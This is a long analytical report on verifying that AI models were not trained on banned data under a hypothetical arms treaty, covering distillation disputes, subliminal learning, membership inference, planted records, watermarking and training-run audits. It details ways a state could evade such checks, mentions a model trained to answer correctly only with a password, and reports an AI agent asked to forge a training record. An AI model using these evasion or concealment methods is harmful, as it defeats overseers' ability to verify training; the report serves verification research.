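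A later accusation had less public evidence behind it. In July, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3. Johnson reported that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Researchers quickly pointed out the lack of evidence, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The dates make it very unlikely that Fable's answers shaped the whole of K3, but they do not rule out the use of those answers in a final round of fine-tuning, which can take hours.

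In September, three American security agencies issued a joint advisory accusing the companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this awareness is an inference and that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. In July, it had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese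 models too.

It is unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor among several. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. The best indirect evidence is that Z.AI missed the planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, Z.AI had no easy replacement for the American models' outputs.

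### What the US government has done

In April 2026, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In the memo, he promised to share information with AI companies and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them.

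American officials also raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

In October, members of both parties proposed a bill to develop federal guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). But by mid-October the government had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over the allegations, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres, but not their access to model outputs.

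The companies' own defences may have had more effect so far. Anthropic said in October that new measures had cut the reasoning text others could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent, but acknowledged that the measures might disrupt some legitimate users.

These measures all work by denying data, and they work only because the teacher model runs on servers that its owner controls. Under a mutual data restriction, a state that distils its own secret model is more worrying, because no foreign company would have a log of the questions.

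### A model trained before the treaty

Suppose a state steals three million records of a rival's missile-launcher movements and trains model A on them. A year later, the two states agree by treaty not to train models on each other's nuclear command data, including launcher movements. The first state deletes the records and truthfully reports the deletion.

It then asks A 500,000 questions, such as where launchers from a certain base usually go after an alert in winter. At 400 tokens each, the answers come to 200 million tokens. To fine-tune model B, which has 100 billion parameters, on one pass through them takes

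6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

about 1 per cent of the monitoring level proposed by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H100 chips could do it in about two hours.

An inspector could search B's entire training set and find no stolen records, and the state's claim that B never trained on them would be literally true. The inspector would find half a million texts about the rival's launchers, but the state could say that its analysts wrote them from satellite images.

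If A answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly, B would also train on 100,000 wrong answers, which the state could no longer check against the deleted records. B might then be too unreliable to target a launcher but still good enough to suggest where to point a satellite.

If the treaty copied the sample clause on personal data, the state would have two years to retire A, which is plenty of time to collect its answers. A ban on training with those answers would have to start on the first day and cover answers saved earlier. Declaring A would also mean admitting that the state stole the records, so it would have a strong reason not to declare it.

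### Subliminal learning

The answers in this example are at least visibly about missile launchers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it.

Researchers gave a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to be obsessed with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers that contained no mention of the trait. When they fine-tuned a student model on these numbers, it sometimes picked up the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a follow-up paper, reports that such a student named the cat as its favourite animal and also produced replies like "Purrfect!"

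The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model, or nearly the same one. Cloud and colleagues argue that training pulls the student's parameters towards the teacher's. A small step towards matching the teacher's numbers also tends to move the student towards the teacher's other behaviour, including the trait, but only if both began with the same parameters.

This condition makes the effect unlikely when a Chinese company trains its own model on Claude's answers. The effect would be more likely in the treaty example, because a state might well make A and B from copies of one model. Inspectors could ask which model B started from and require a different one.

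The experiment passed on a preference, which is much simpler than a launch procedure or a map of bases. Nobody has shown that number sequences can carry such detailed facts. The follow-up's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, so the effect may not occur in other kinds of training. Later work has found that training data can pass a content screen and still change a model's behaviour.

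### Simulators and permitted sources

A simulator can carry information from banned data even if no model has trained on that data. Suppose an engineer takes 1,000 banned recordings of missile launches and measures how long the motors burn, how fast the missiles accelerate and how bright they appear. The engineer then uses these values in a simulator to generate a million artificial launches. The new dataset contains none of the recordings, but a warning model trained on it would benefit from the measurements.

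Another engineer might legally estimate similar values from textbooks and public videos. An inspector could not tell the two datasets apart from the simulated launches, so the provenance records would have to show where the simulator's settings came from.

Inference from permitted sources is harder still to restrict, because the state may never have held the banned data. A model could combine commercial satellite images, road maps and local news about road closures to estimate where a rival keeps its launchers. A treaty that prevented this would have to forbid a conclusion rather than a dataset, and intelligence analysts already reach such conclusions without AI. Negotiators would do better to leave this kind of inference out of the treaty.

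### Three ways to define the banned data

The table compares three definitions that negotiators could use. The broadest would apply in addition to a ban on the files themselves.

| Definition | What it misses | Permitted uses it would wrongly forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Exact files | Translations, paraphrases, model answers and simulations based on the files | Very few, such as training on a file that its owner has since published |
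| Information derived from the files | The same facts inferred from permitted sources | Training on histories and news reports that draw on leaked files, or on accident statistics |
| Any output of a model trained on the files | Summaries written by people, and simulators tuned by hand | Training on that model's recipes, computer code or translations of weather reports |

A ban on exact files is the easiest to check because software can look for matches, but the state in the treaty example could evade it in an afternoon. A ban on derived information comes closest to covering what the rivals care about, but it is harder to check because a fact doesn't show where it came from. If a model has learned that a base has twelve launchers, the number could have come from a stolen file or a newspaper.

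A ban on any output avoids that problem, because an inspector needs to know only which model produced a text. But if a leaked medical file was in the web text that trained a popular chatbot, everything the chatbot wrote would become banned data. People post chatbot writing online, so the next frontier model would probably train on some of it. If the ban extended to that model's outputs too, it would soon cover most of the industry, but if it did not, a state could evade it by passing the information through one extra model.

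According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, the Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would stop the US Department of Defense from using certain Chinese models and any "derivative models". It defines these broadly, as models whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive "substantially" from a restricted model, including through distillation. The word "substantially" excludes a model that learned from a few stray outputs, but someone would have to decide how many outputs are enough to count. Because the bill covers only what one department may use, a mistake in that judgment might lose a company a contract, whereas the same mistake under a treaty could lead one nuclear power to accuse another of cheating.

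A narrower rule would ban training on the exact files and on any output about the restricted subject from a model trained on those files. Developers of covered models would have to record which model or simulator produced each synthetic dataset. Text already in the public domain would be exempt. The state in the example could train B on A's weather translations but not on A's answers about launchers. The rule would still depend on the state declaring A or the rival discovering it.

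## Testing a finished model for banned data

A state that can query its rival's model or has a copy of it, but sees none of the training records, would have to look for signs of banned data in the model's output. It could test whether the model predicts certain documents suspiciously well, check whether it reproduces false records planted in an archive, or ask questions that the model should be able to answer only if it was trained on the banned data. These methods can sometimes provide strong evidence that a developer used certain data, but a negative result provides very little evidence that the developer didn't use it.

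### How membership inference works

Researchers developed membership inference to study privacy. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on hospital discharge records, where finding out that someone's record is in the training data reveals that they were in hospital.

With a language model, the simplest version uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens,

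loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Training lowers the loss on the training text. Some texts, such as standard forms, have a low loss anyway, so an analyst has to compare the suspect text with similar ones:

1. Measure the model's loss on a suspect report. Say it is 2.1.
2. Measure the loss on 1,000 similar reports that the developer cannot have used.
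3. Choose a threshold. If 10 of the 1,000 reports score below 2.2, a threshold of 2.2 has a false positive rate of 1 per cent.
4. Flag the suspect report, because 2.1 is below the threshold.

The true positive rate is the share of actual training documents that the test flags. An analyst can measure this rate only on a model whose training data is public. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more training documents. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random unused one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

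### Why most flags can be wrong

Now suppose the state fears that its rival has trained on part of an archive of 100,000 documents. It doesn't know which part, so it tests them all. In an experiment by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, the main test flagged 3.8 per cent of training documents at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. At those rates, the state could expect these results:

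| Documents the rival used | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

If the rival used only 200 documents, more than 99 flags in 100 are false. Even if the test caught all 200, five in six flags would be false, because the unused documents far outnumber the used ones. A stricter threshold would not help much. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the test caught only 0.19 per cent of training documents, so the state would get about 100 false flags and probably no correct ones.

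### Results on large language models

In 2024, membership inference looked close to useless on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. One reason is that developers usually train a model on each document only about once, among billions of others. Another is that documents share wording. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia text left out of training also appeared in the training data.

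A stronger kind of test trains many reference models, some with the suspect document and some without, to learn how each group behaves. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters each. The test beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. Of the 1,000 documents it most confidently marked as training data, 287 had never been in the training set. Guessing would have produced about 500 errors, because half the documents in the pool were training documents. For many documents, the verdict could change with the random order of the training data.

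Results from 2026 are similar. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared documents a model had seen by a certain point in its training with documents it was due to see later, which avoids differences in date or topic. None of six published tests did significantly better than chance on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) tried 18 tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other data. Scores improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off, so there is little reason to expect frontier models to be easy to test.

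Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted 7,814 extra documents. They chose each one by coin flip from a pair of similar documents. They used the institute's own model, trained identically except for the inserted documents, as the reference. No inspector would have such a reference, and even with it the main test detected only 3.8 per cent of documents inserted once. Adjusting for random variation within each document and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31 per cent, but only to 12.5 per cent for research papers.

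Repetition makes detection easier. The test caught about 79 per cent of research papers that appeared eight times in the training data, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. A state that fine-tuned a model on a small archive many times would therefore be easier to catch. If it expected a test, it could train on the archive only once to make detection harder.

### Why nobody knows the real false positive rate

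Nobody can efficiently retrain a large model without the suspect document, so the analyst in step 2 has to rely on other documents. Zhang and colleagues consider this a poor substitute. If the other documents are newer, the model may predict them less well simply because they discuss later events. Wang and colleagues describe a program that sorted old Wikipedia articles from new ones by their words alone, without using the model. It found 94.7 per cent of the supposed training articles at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, far better than the best membership test on the same articles.

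Even unpublished drafts, which seem a fairer comparison, can wrongly suggest that a model trained on the published text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally well have picked Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict their text better with the name Harry Potter, because it had trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles about them.

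Banaei and colleagues found that adding research papers to the training data made a model better at predicting other research papers that were not in it. This improvement was larger than the extra effect of including a particular paper. When they compared 13 unused papers with unused forum posts, the test wrongly concluded that the papers were training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A model trained on published missile research might similarly appear to have trained on a rival's secret missile reports.

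An accused state could discredit a test result by showing that the test also flags documents that closely resemble the training data but were not used in training. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an accused party doing this after an investigator presents a test result to a judge.

Testing many documents together is far more powerful than testing them one at a time, if the comparison is fair. With their near-ideal reference, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the inserted documents, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. With an earlier public version of the model as the reference, they needed 87 pairs. But the comparison requires similar documents that the rival could not have used, and a state whose whole archive has been stolen may have none left.

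### Planted records

Planted records avoid this problem because the state creates the comparison itself. Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to recognise copies. A state could add a fictitious spare part to a repair log and give it a random nine-digit serial number. It could later measure the rival model's loss on the planted number and on 999,999 random alternatives.

If the model never learned from the planted record, the real number is no more likely to rank near the top than any other candidate. Zhang and colleagues show that the chance that it ranks in the top k of N candidates is at most k/N. It would therefore rank in the top 10 of a million by chance at most once in 100,000 tests, whatever else the rival had trained on. This bound holds only if the number is truly random and does not influence any other text that the rival might collect.

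To convince other countries, the state would also have to show that it chose the number before the test. It could give a neutral body a hash commitment to the record in advance, with random text added so that nobody could find the number by trying all billion possibilities. A positive result would then be good evidence that information from the archive had reached the model. It would not show who stole the archive, or whether the developer trained on the files or on another model's outputs. A dishonest state could also frame its rival by slipping the record into data that the rival was likely to collect.

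The main weakness is that a model may not learn the planted record well enough. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted invented passages in books used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Short and medium-length passages repeated 100 times were undetectable. Passages of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75. However, a thief would probably notice so many copies, and software that removes duplicates could delete them.

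Using many different records may be better. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, used random strings already in the data, such as shortened web links and file fingerprints, and compared each with 127 newly generated ones. With 100 strings per dataset, they identified every training dataset they tried, in models with up to 12 billion parameters, and had no false alarms in seven checks on unused data. If a military archive already contains random message codes, this method could work even on files stolen before anyone planted a record. Rossi and colleagues think developers would struggle to remove all such strings from web data, but a state could easily remove them from a small archive.

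Another option is to mark the writing itself. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, used a program to paraphrase documents so that their word choices followed a secret pattern. They detected the pattern reliably in models trained on enough of the marked text, but results were near chance at the lowest exposure. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, made secretly chosen pairs of words appear together more often. They detected this in 58 of 60 fine-tuned models, using 20,000 outputs from each and no access to the models' probabilities, but they tested only fine-tuning. A developer who rewrote the documents thoroughly would probably destroy either kind of mark.

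### A negative result says very little

A test that misses most training documents can hardly support an exclusion claim. Suppose a Verifier thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival trained on a certain document. It runs the main test from Banaei and colleagues, which does not flag the document. The chance is now

0.962 ÷ (0.962 + 0.990) = 49 per cent.

The Verifier has learned almost nothing, even with a reference model it could never obtain in practice.

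A Prover can also make detection harder. When Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in training documents, the tests classified the documents as unused, often more confidently than they did documents that really were unused. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that paraphrasing also breaks the match with the original text. A Prover could also use banned documents early in training, since their effect can fade. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents inserted early kept at most 21 per cent of their initial effect by the end of that stage of training. A Prover could run the Verifier's tests privately and continue training until the model passed. Memorization tests that compare saved versions of a model can reveal more, but they need the developer's records.

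Planted records also can't show that a model was not trained on the data. Rossi and colleagues treat the absence of a significant signal as inconclusive, since the model may have trained on the data without learning the planted strings.

### What a model's abilities show about its data

Capability tests measure what a model can do, which may matter more to a rival than how it learned to do it, but they are weak evidence about training data. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI partly because ChatGPT could summarise their books, which it could have learned to do from encyclopedia articles. A model that correctly describes a rival's launch procedure might likewise have learned it from a defector's published memoir.

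A low score is also ambiguous. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models without data on hazardous biology, and the models did badly on questions about it. But a model trained on that data would also do badly if its developer had then trained it to give wrong answers. A state could even train its model to answer correctly only when the prompt contained a password.

Capability tests are more useful when they ask questions whose answers exist only in the secret archive. If a model repeatedly gives the correct answer, that is evidence that the rival trained it on the archive. The best questions ask for a detail from a planted record, such as a nine-digit number, because a model is very unlikely to guess it. However, models rarely repeat text they have seen only once. Hayes and colleagues estimated that, among the training documents their test correctly identified, even the easiest to extract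 would take more than 230,000 attempts to reproduce.

### Who would allow the test?

Most of these tests need the model's probability for every token of the suspect text. To check a military model for a stolen launch manual, the Verifier would have to run the manual through that model. If the Prover controlled the computer, it could copy the manual during the test, even if it had never stolen it.

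The Prover would also have reasons to refuse. A rival that asked a targeting model enough questions could find out which of its own forces the model recognises. The rival could also use the answers for distillation, and the test by Huang and colleagues would give it 20,000 outputs. Limiting the number of queries would reduce these risks but make the test weaker. The Verifier would still need proof that it was testing the model the military actually uses.

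A state can avoid these problems when its rival, or a company in the rival's country, releases a model openly. The state can then download the weights and run any test on its own computers without asking permission or revealing its secrets. These tests could show that a public frontier model was trained on banned data, but they would not show whether a private military version was.

### Using a test to trigger an inspection

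These tests are most useful for deciding what to investigate further. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers already use membership inference to narrow down a large set of model outputs before people check them for memorized text. The exact false positive rate matters less for this purpose, because a false alarm only wastes some of the checkers' time.

A treaty could similarly allow a state to demand an inspection when a test for a planted record gave a result with at most a 1 in 10,000 probability of occurring by chance. A state that tested 50 models a year, once each, would cause a mistaken inspection about once every 200 years. The inspectors would examine the training records, so nobody would have to treat the test as proof of a violation.

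The possibility of inspection could also discourage cheating. A state that stole an archive would not know which records were false, so it would have to rewrite or discard much of the archive to be safe. That would take effort and might remove the details that made the data worth stealing.

Ordinary membership tests should have a smaller role, since a state could get the result it wanted by choosing misleading comparison documents. The treaty could require both sides to agree on the test and the comparison documents in advance, and limit each state to a few inspections a year based on these tests. Without such a limit, either state could use weak results as an excuse to search the other's files.

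## Checking a training run against its records

Inspectors who get access to a rival's training records still have to find out whether the records are true and complete. Two systems address this problem: Proof-of-Training-Data, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, and Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026.

Both rely on replay, which is very good at exposing a false step. But a small archive takes up only a few training steps, so a Verifier who replays a random sample of the run will probably miss them.

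### What the Prover hands over

A Proof-of-Training-Data protocol should almost always accept honest declarations of the training data and reject false ones. The Verifier could check a declaration by repeating the whole training run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it inspected combined.

The Prover instead hands over a transcript of the run, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved at regular intervals). Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had already suggested that rival states could use such transcripts to check each other's training.

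Researchers designed an earlier scheme, Proof-of-Learning, to settle disputes over who owns a model. It only had to defeat thieves whose forged transcripts would cost less than the original training. A state hiding a treaty violation might be willing to spend more, so Proof-of-Training-Data has to withstand any forgery that is practically possible. Choi and colleagues describe their checks as heuristics and do not prove that they meet this standard.

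A Prover could forge a transcript either by inventing checkpoints that the declared data would never produce or by finding a permitted dataset that leads to the forbidden model.

### How hashes fix the order of the data

Hash commitments defend against a specially built dataset. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. By giving the Verifier a file's hash before training, the Prover commits to the file without revealing it. When the Prover later produces the file, the Verifier computes its hash and checks that it matches the original.

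Hashing the dataset alone is not enough, because the order of the data also matters. Attackers can push a model's weights in a chosen direction by rearranging ordinary training examples or by adding artificial ones. Choi and colleagues therefore take the order out of the Prover's hands. They compute a random seed, s, from the dataset itself:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r )

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The Prover chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public program then turns s into the model's starting weights and the order of the documents.

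If the Prover alters a single document, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and the position of every document. The Prover therefore can't tailor a document to the weights the model will have when training reaches it, because any edit to the document would change those weights. Baker and colleagues rate this as a powerful defence. They also describe a trick in which the "training" code could overwrite the weights with finished values hidden in the data. A replay would reproduce the same result, so inspectors have to examine the code as well.

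The seed covers only the data that the Prover declares. A Prover could hash a truthful list of permitted documents, follow the required order, and insert extra batches of banned documents between the declared ones.

### A trace of recent training

To check every checkpoint without repeating all the training, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it. They measure memorization of a document d by a model with weights W as

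M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d.

M is positive when the model predicts d better than comparable documents that it has not trained on. The test then looks at how much M rises between one checkpoint and the next:

ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

For example, suppose the model's loss is 3.20 on both a document and the held-out set at one checkpoint. At the next checkpoint, its loss is 3.05 on the document and 3.15 on the held-out set. M has risen from 0 to 0.10, which suggests that the model trained on the document between the two checkpoints.

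This is a much fairer test than membership inference on a finished model because the Verifier has checkpoints from just before and just after the document's supposed use, and the seed determines which documents are randomly held out from the same dataset. In the experiments, memorization usually peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the data, then slowly faded. The peak was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training.

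The same measurements can show whether the Prover skipped some of the declared data, perhaps to make room for something else. Skipped documents should score like held-out ones, so about 10 per cent of them should fall in the lowest tenth of held-out scores. Far fewer should score that low if the model trained on them. If 2 per cent of the documents in a segment (the data between two checkpoints) score that low, the Prover skipped at most about 2 ÷ 10 = 20 per cent of the segment.

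The Verifier can run these tests on 1 per cent of the documents. For each segment it needs four sets of loss measurements, and measuring a loss takes about a third as much computing as training on the same text. The total is 4 × 0.01 × ⅓, or about 1.3 per cent of the computing used in the original training, not counting replay.

The memorization test is weak without replay. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated a dishonest trainer who altered updates to the language model Qwen3-4B to change its answers in chosen cases. When the trainer only had to pass a version of the memorization test, 86 per cent of the attacks succeeded, the same share as with no verification. That comparison left out the replay that Choi and colleagues include in their full protocol.

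### How replay works

To replay a segment, the Verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the declared data with the declared settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Even an honest record will not match exactly, because chips round their results and different chips add numbers in different orders, so tiny differences build up. The Verifier has to allow for these differences, but a large allowance would let a dishonest Prover hide small changes.

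Su and colleagues measured these honest differences on ten types of graphics processor, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They compared gradients, which give the direction and size of the change training would make to each parameter, and set the limit at three times the honest differences. When the simulated trainer changed one token of the declared input to Qwen3-4B, the differences averaged about 700 times the limit. One token would matter less in a frontier model's much larger batches, but an archive of millions of tokens should stand out clearly in any step the Verifier replays.

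### What Choi and colleagues caught and missed

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, in 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. They ran some of the tests on other models with up to a billion parameters.

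They first joined the early checkpoints of one run to the later checkpoints of another, as a Prover might do to hide the second run's early data. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data used before it. When they added invented checkpoints to smooth the jump, those checkpoints failed the memorization test. The tests also distinguished honest training from a segment in which the trainer had skipped only 5 per cent of the declared data.

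Undeclared additions were harder to find. The researchers added 5 per cent more data, taken from computer code, to a single segment. The memorization test showed nothing unusual, because a Verifier cannot test documents it doesn't know about. But the weights changed more than usual during that segment, and a replay confirmed that the record was false.

Five per cent of a segment is about 25 million tokens, five times the size of a secret archive of 5 million tokens. Choi and colleagues concede that their defences would not detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. A launch manual may be no longer than a book, and they say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations, which can involve a single book.

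The Prover could also hide the unusual change in the weights by skipping as much declared data as it adds, or by lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, without declaring it. For a 5-million-token archive, the first method means skipping about 1 per cent of one segment, much less than the smallest omission in the experiments. The Verifier would then have no reason to suspect one segment more than another. If it replayed one of the 18 segments at random, it would have a 1 in 18 chance of choosing the right one.

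### A record of every step

Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart leave long stretches in which a Prover can insert undeclared data. The Training Witnesses system of Liu and Sharma instead runs a recording program alongside the training, which does the following at each step:

1. Before the step, it records hashes of the batch of data, a compressed "sketch" of the model's parameters, and a hash of the optimiser's state (the running figures that help set the size of each update).
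2. After the step, it records the new sketch and the new optimiser state.
3. It uses the record so far to generate a random number, which decides whether to replay the step. The trainer has already committed to the result by then.
4. If the number selects the step, the program repeats it and compares the results.
5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, then replaces the signing key.

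The records form a chain because each step has to begin with the parameters that the previous step produced. A trainer therefore cannot remove a record or insert an extra step between two others without breaking the chain. To train on banned data within the recorded run, the trainer would have to record a banned batch as a permitted one, and a replay would expose the difference.

Hashing billions of parameters at every step would be slow, so the program makes the sketch first. It multiplies each table of parameters by a fixed, narrow table of numbers, which reduces a long row of parameters to a few weighted sums. If the sketch reduces a row of 1,000 parameters to 10 sums, any change that leaves all 10 sums the same must alter at least 11 of the parameters, so a trainer can't change just a few parameters unnoticed. Liu and Sharma also tried to defeat the sketch by adjusting a 100-million-parameter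 model to match it, but the sketch detected every change that meaningfully altered the model's output.

The program makes two kinds of data hash. An exact hash ties the whole batch to the record. A rolling hash gives a fingerprint for every run of L consecutive tokens, t₁ to t_L:

h = (t₁a^(L−1) + t₂a^(L−2) + … + t_L) mod p,

where a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. The program can cheaply update this fingerprint as it moves along the text one token at a time. To ask whether the training included a document, the Verifier computes the document's fingerprints and looks for them in the record. If none appear, and the record is complete and true, the trainer did not use any passage of that length from the document. Choi and colleagues' memorization test can support only the claim that a model trained on something, while this search can also support an exclusion claim.

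Liu and Sharma measured the system's overhead on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, replaying 1 per cent of training steps. The system added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use when they split a 2-billion-parameter model across two processors. Splitting the model this way favours the system, because it can do some of its work while the processors exchange data. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, and nobody has published a test at that scale.

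In detection tests, replaying 1 per cent of steps exposed the tampering almost every time, at every level of tampering that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. But the tests used tampering spread evenly over the run, so many steps were false. A state with a small archive would instead concentrate its tampering in a few steps.

### How much of the run to replay

If the Verifier replays each step with probability p, and k steps are false, the chance of replaying at least one false step is

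1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A secret archive of 5 million tokens would fill about 10 steps with batches the size of those in the GPT-2 experiment. Replaying 1 per cent of steps would catch it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, while replaying 30 per cent would raise that to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent.

Developers of large models commonly use batches of several million tokens, which makes detection much harder:

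| Batch size | Steps the archive fills | Caught if 1% of steps are replayed | Caught if 30% are replayed | Share to replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 491,520 tokens | 10 | 10% | 97% | 26% |
| 2 million tokens | 3 | 3% | 66% | 63% |
| 5 million tokens or more | 1 | 1% | 30% | 95% |

In the last row, the Verifier must repeat 95 per cent of the training to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one false step, so sampling no longer has an advantage.

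A Prover would therefore pack the archive into as few steps as possible, but this could defeat its purpose. A model may learn little from one pass through a text, and later training can gradually erase what it did learn. If the Prover repeated the archive ten times in the small batches of the first row, about 100 steps would be false, and replaying 1 per cent of steps would have a 63 per cent chance of catching it. The chance would be the same if the Prover used the archive once in each of ten separate runs.

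The Verifier could also check some parts of the run more closely than others. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that the Verifier could replay every declared fine-tuning run in full. It could also replay the last part of pretraining in full, since the model has the least time to forget data used there, and sample the rest. A Prover could then hide the archive only where the model would be likely to forget much of it. This seems a better use of compute than sampling the whole run at one rate.

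Two governments may find the cost acceptable. Replaying 30 per cent of a training run that used $100 million of computing would cost roughly $30 million. Shavit warns that developers would accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent one, and that demanding the strictest possible verification may make states less likely to comply.

### Storage and the length of each interval

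A Verifier that replays steps after the run has ended needs a checkpoint to start from, but saving one at every step takes a lot of storage. Su and colleagues calculated how much evidence the Prover would have to keep for a million-step run that adjusts only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. With a checkpoint at every step, it would keep about 91 tebibytes (a tebibyte is slightly more than a terabyte). With one every 2,000 steps, it would keep 46 gibibytes, nearly 2,000 times less.

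At that spacing, replaying 5 per cent of the intervals added 14.3 per cent to the computation the run required. That figure covers five verifiers, who each replay the intervals and then vote.

But longer intervals make a small archive harder to find. Ten consecutive false steps would probably all fall within one interval of 2,000 steps, so replaying 5 per cent of the intervals would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding them. Replaying 5 per cent of individual steps would have a 40 per cent chance. The longer intervals therefore save 99.95 per cent of the storage but reduce the Verifier's chance of catching this kind of cheating by seven-eighths.

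Su and colleagues wrote for companies that hire someone else to train a model. To make up for the low rate of replay, they require the trainer to pay a deposit, which it loses if a replay fails. For the run above, the deposit would be about $493. A treaty would need a penalty that matters to a government, such as the collapse of the agreement or the loss of its own right to inspect.

### Who controls the recording program

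Training Witnesses avoids most of the storage by replaying a step almost immediately, while the necessary data is still in the computer. But the replay then happens on the Prover's own machines, and the recording program that triggers it runs there too.

Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter this program, imitate it or extract its code. Their version protects its secret keys by scrambling the code to make it very hard to analyse. They tested it by giving a copy to an AI agent running the Chinese model Kimi K3 and asking it to produce a valid but false record, which it failed to do in eight hours. They did not have a full professional security audit done.

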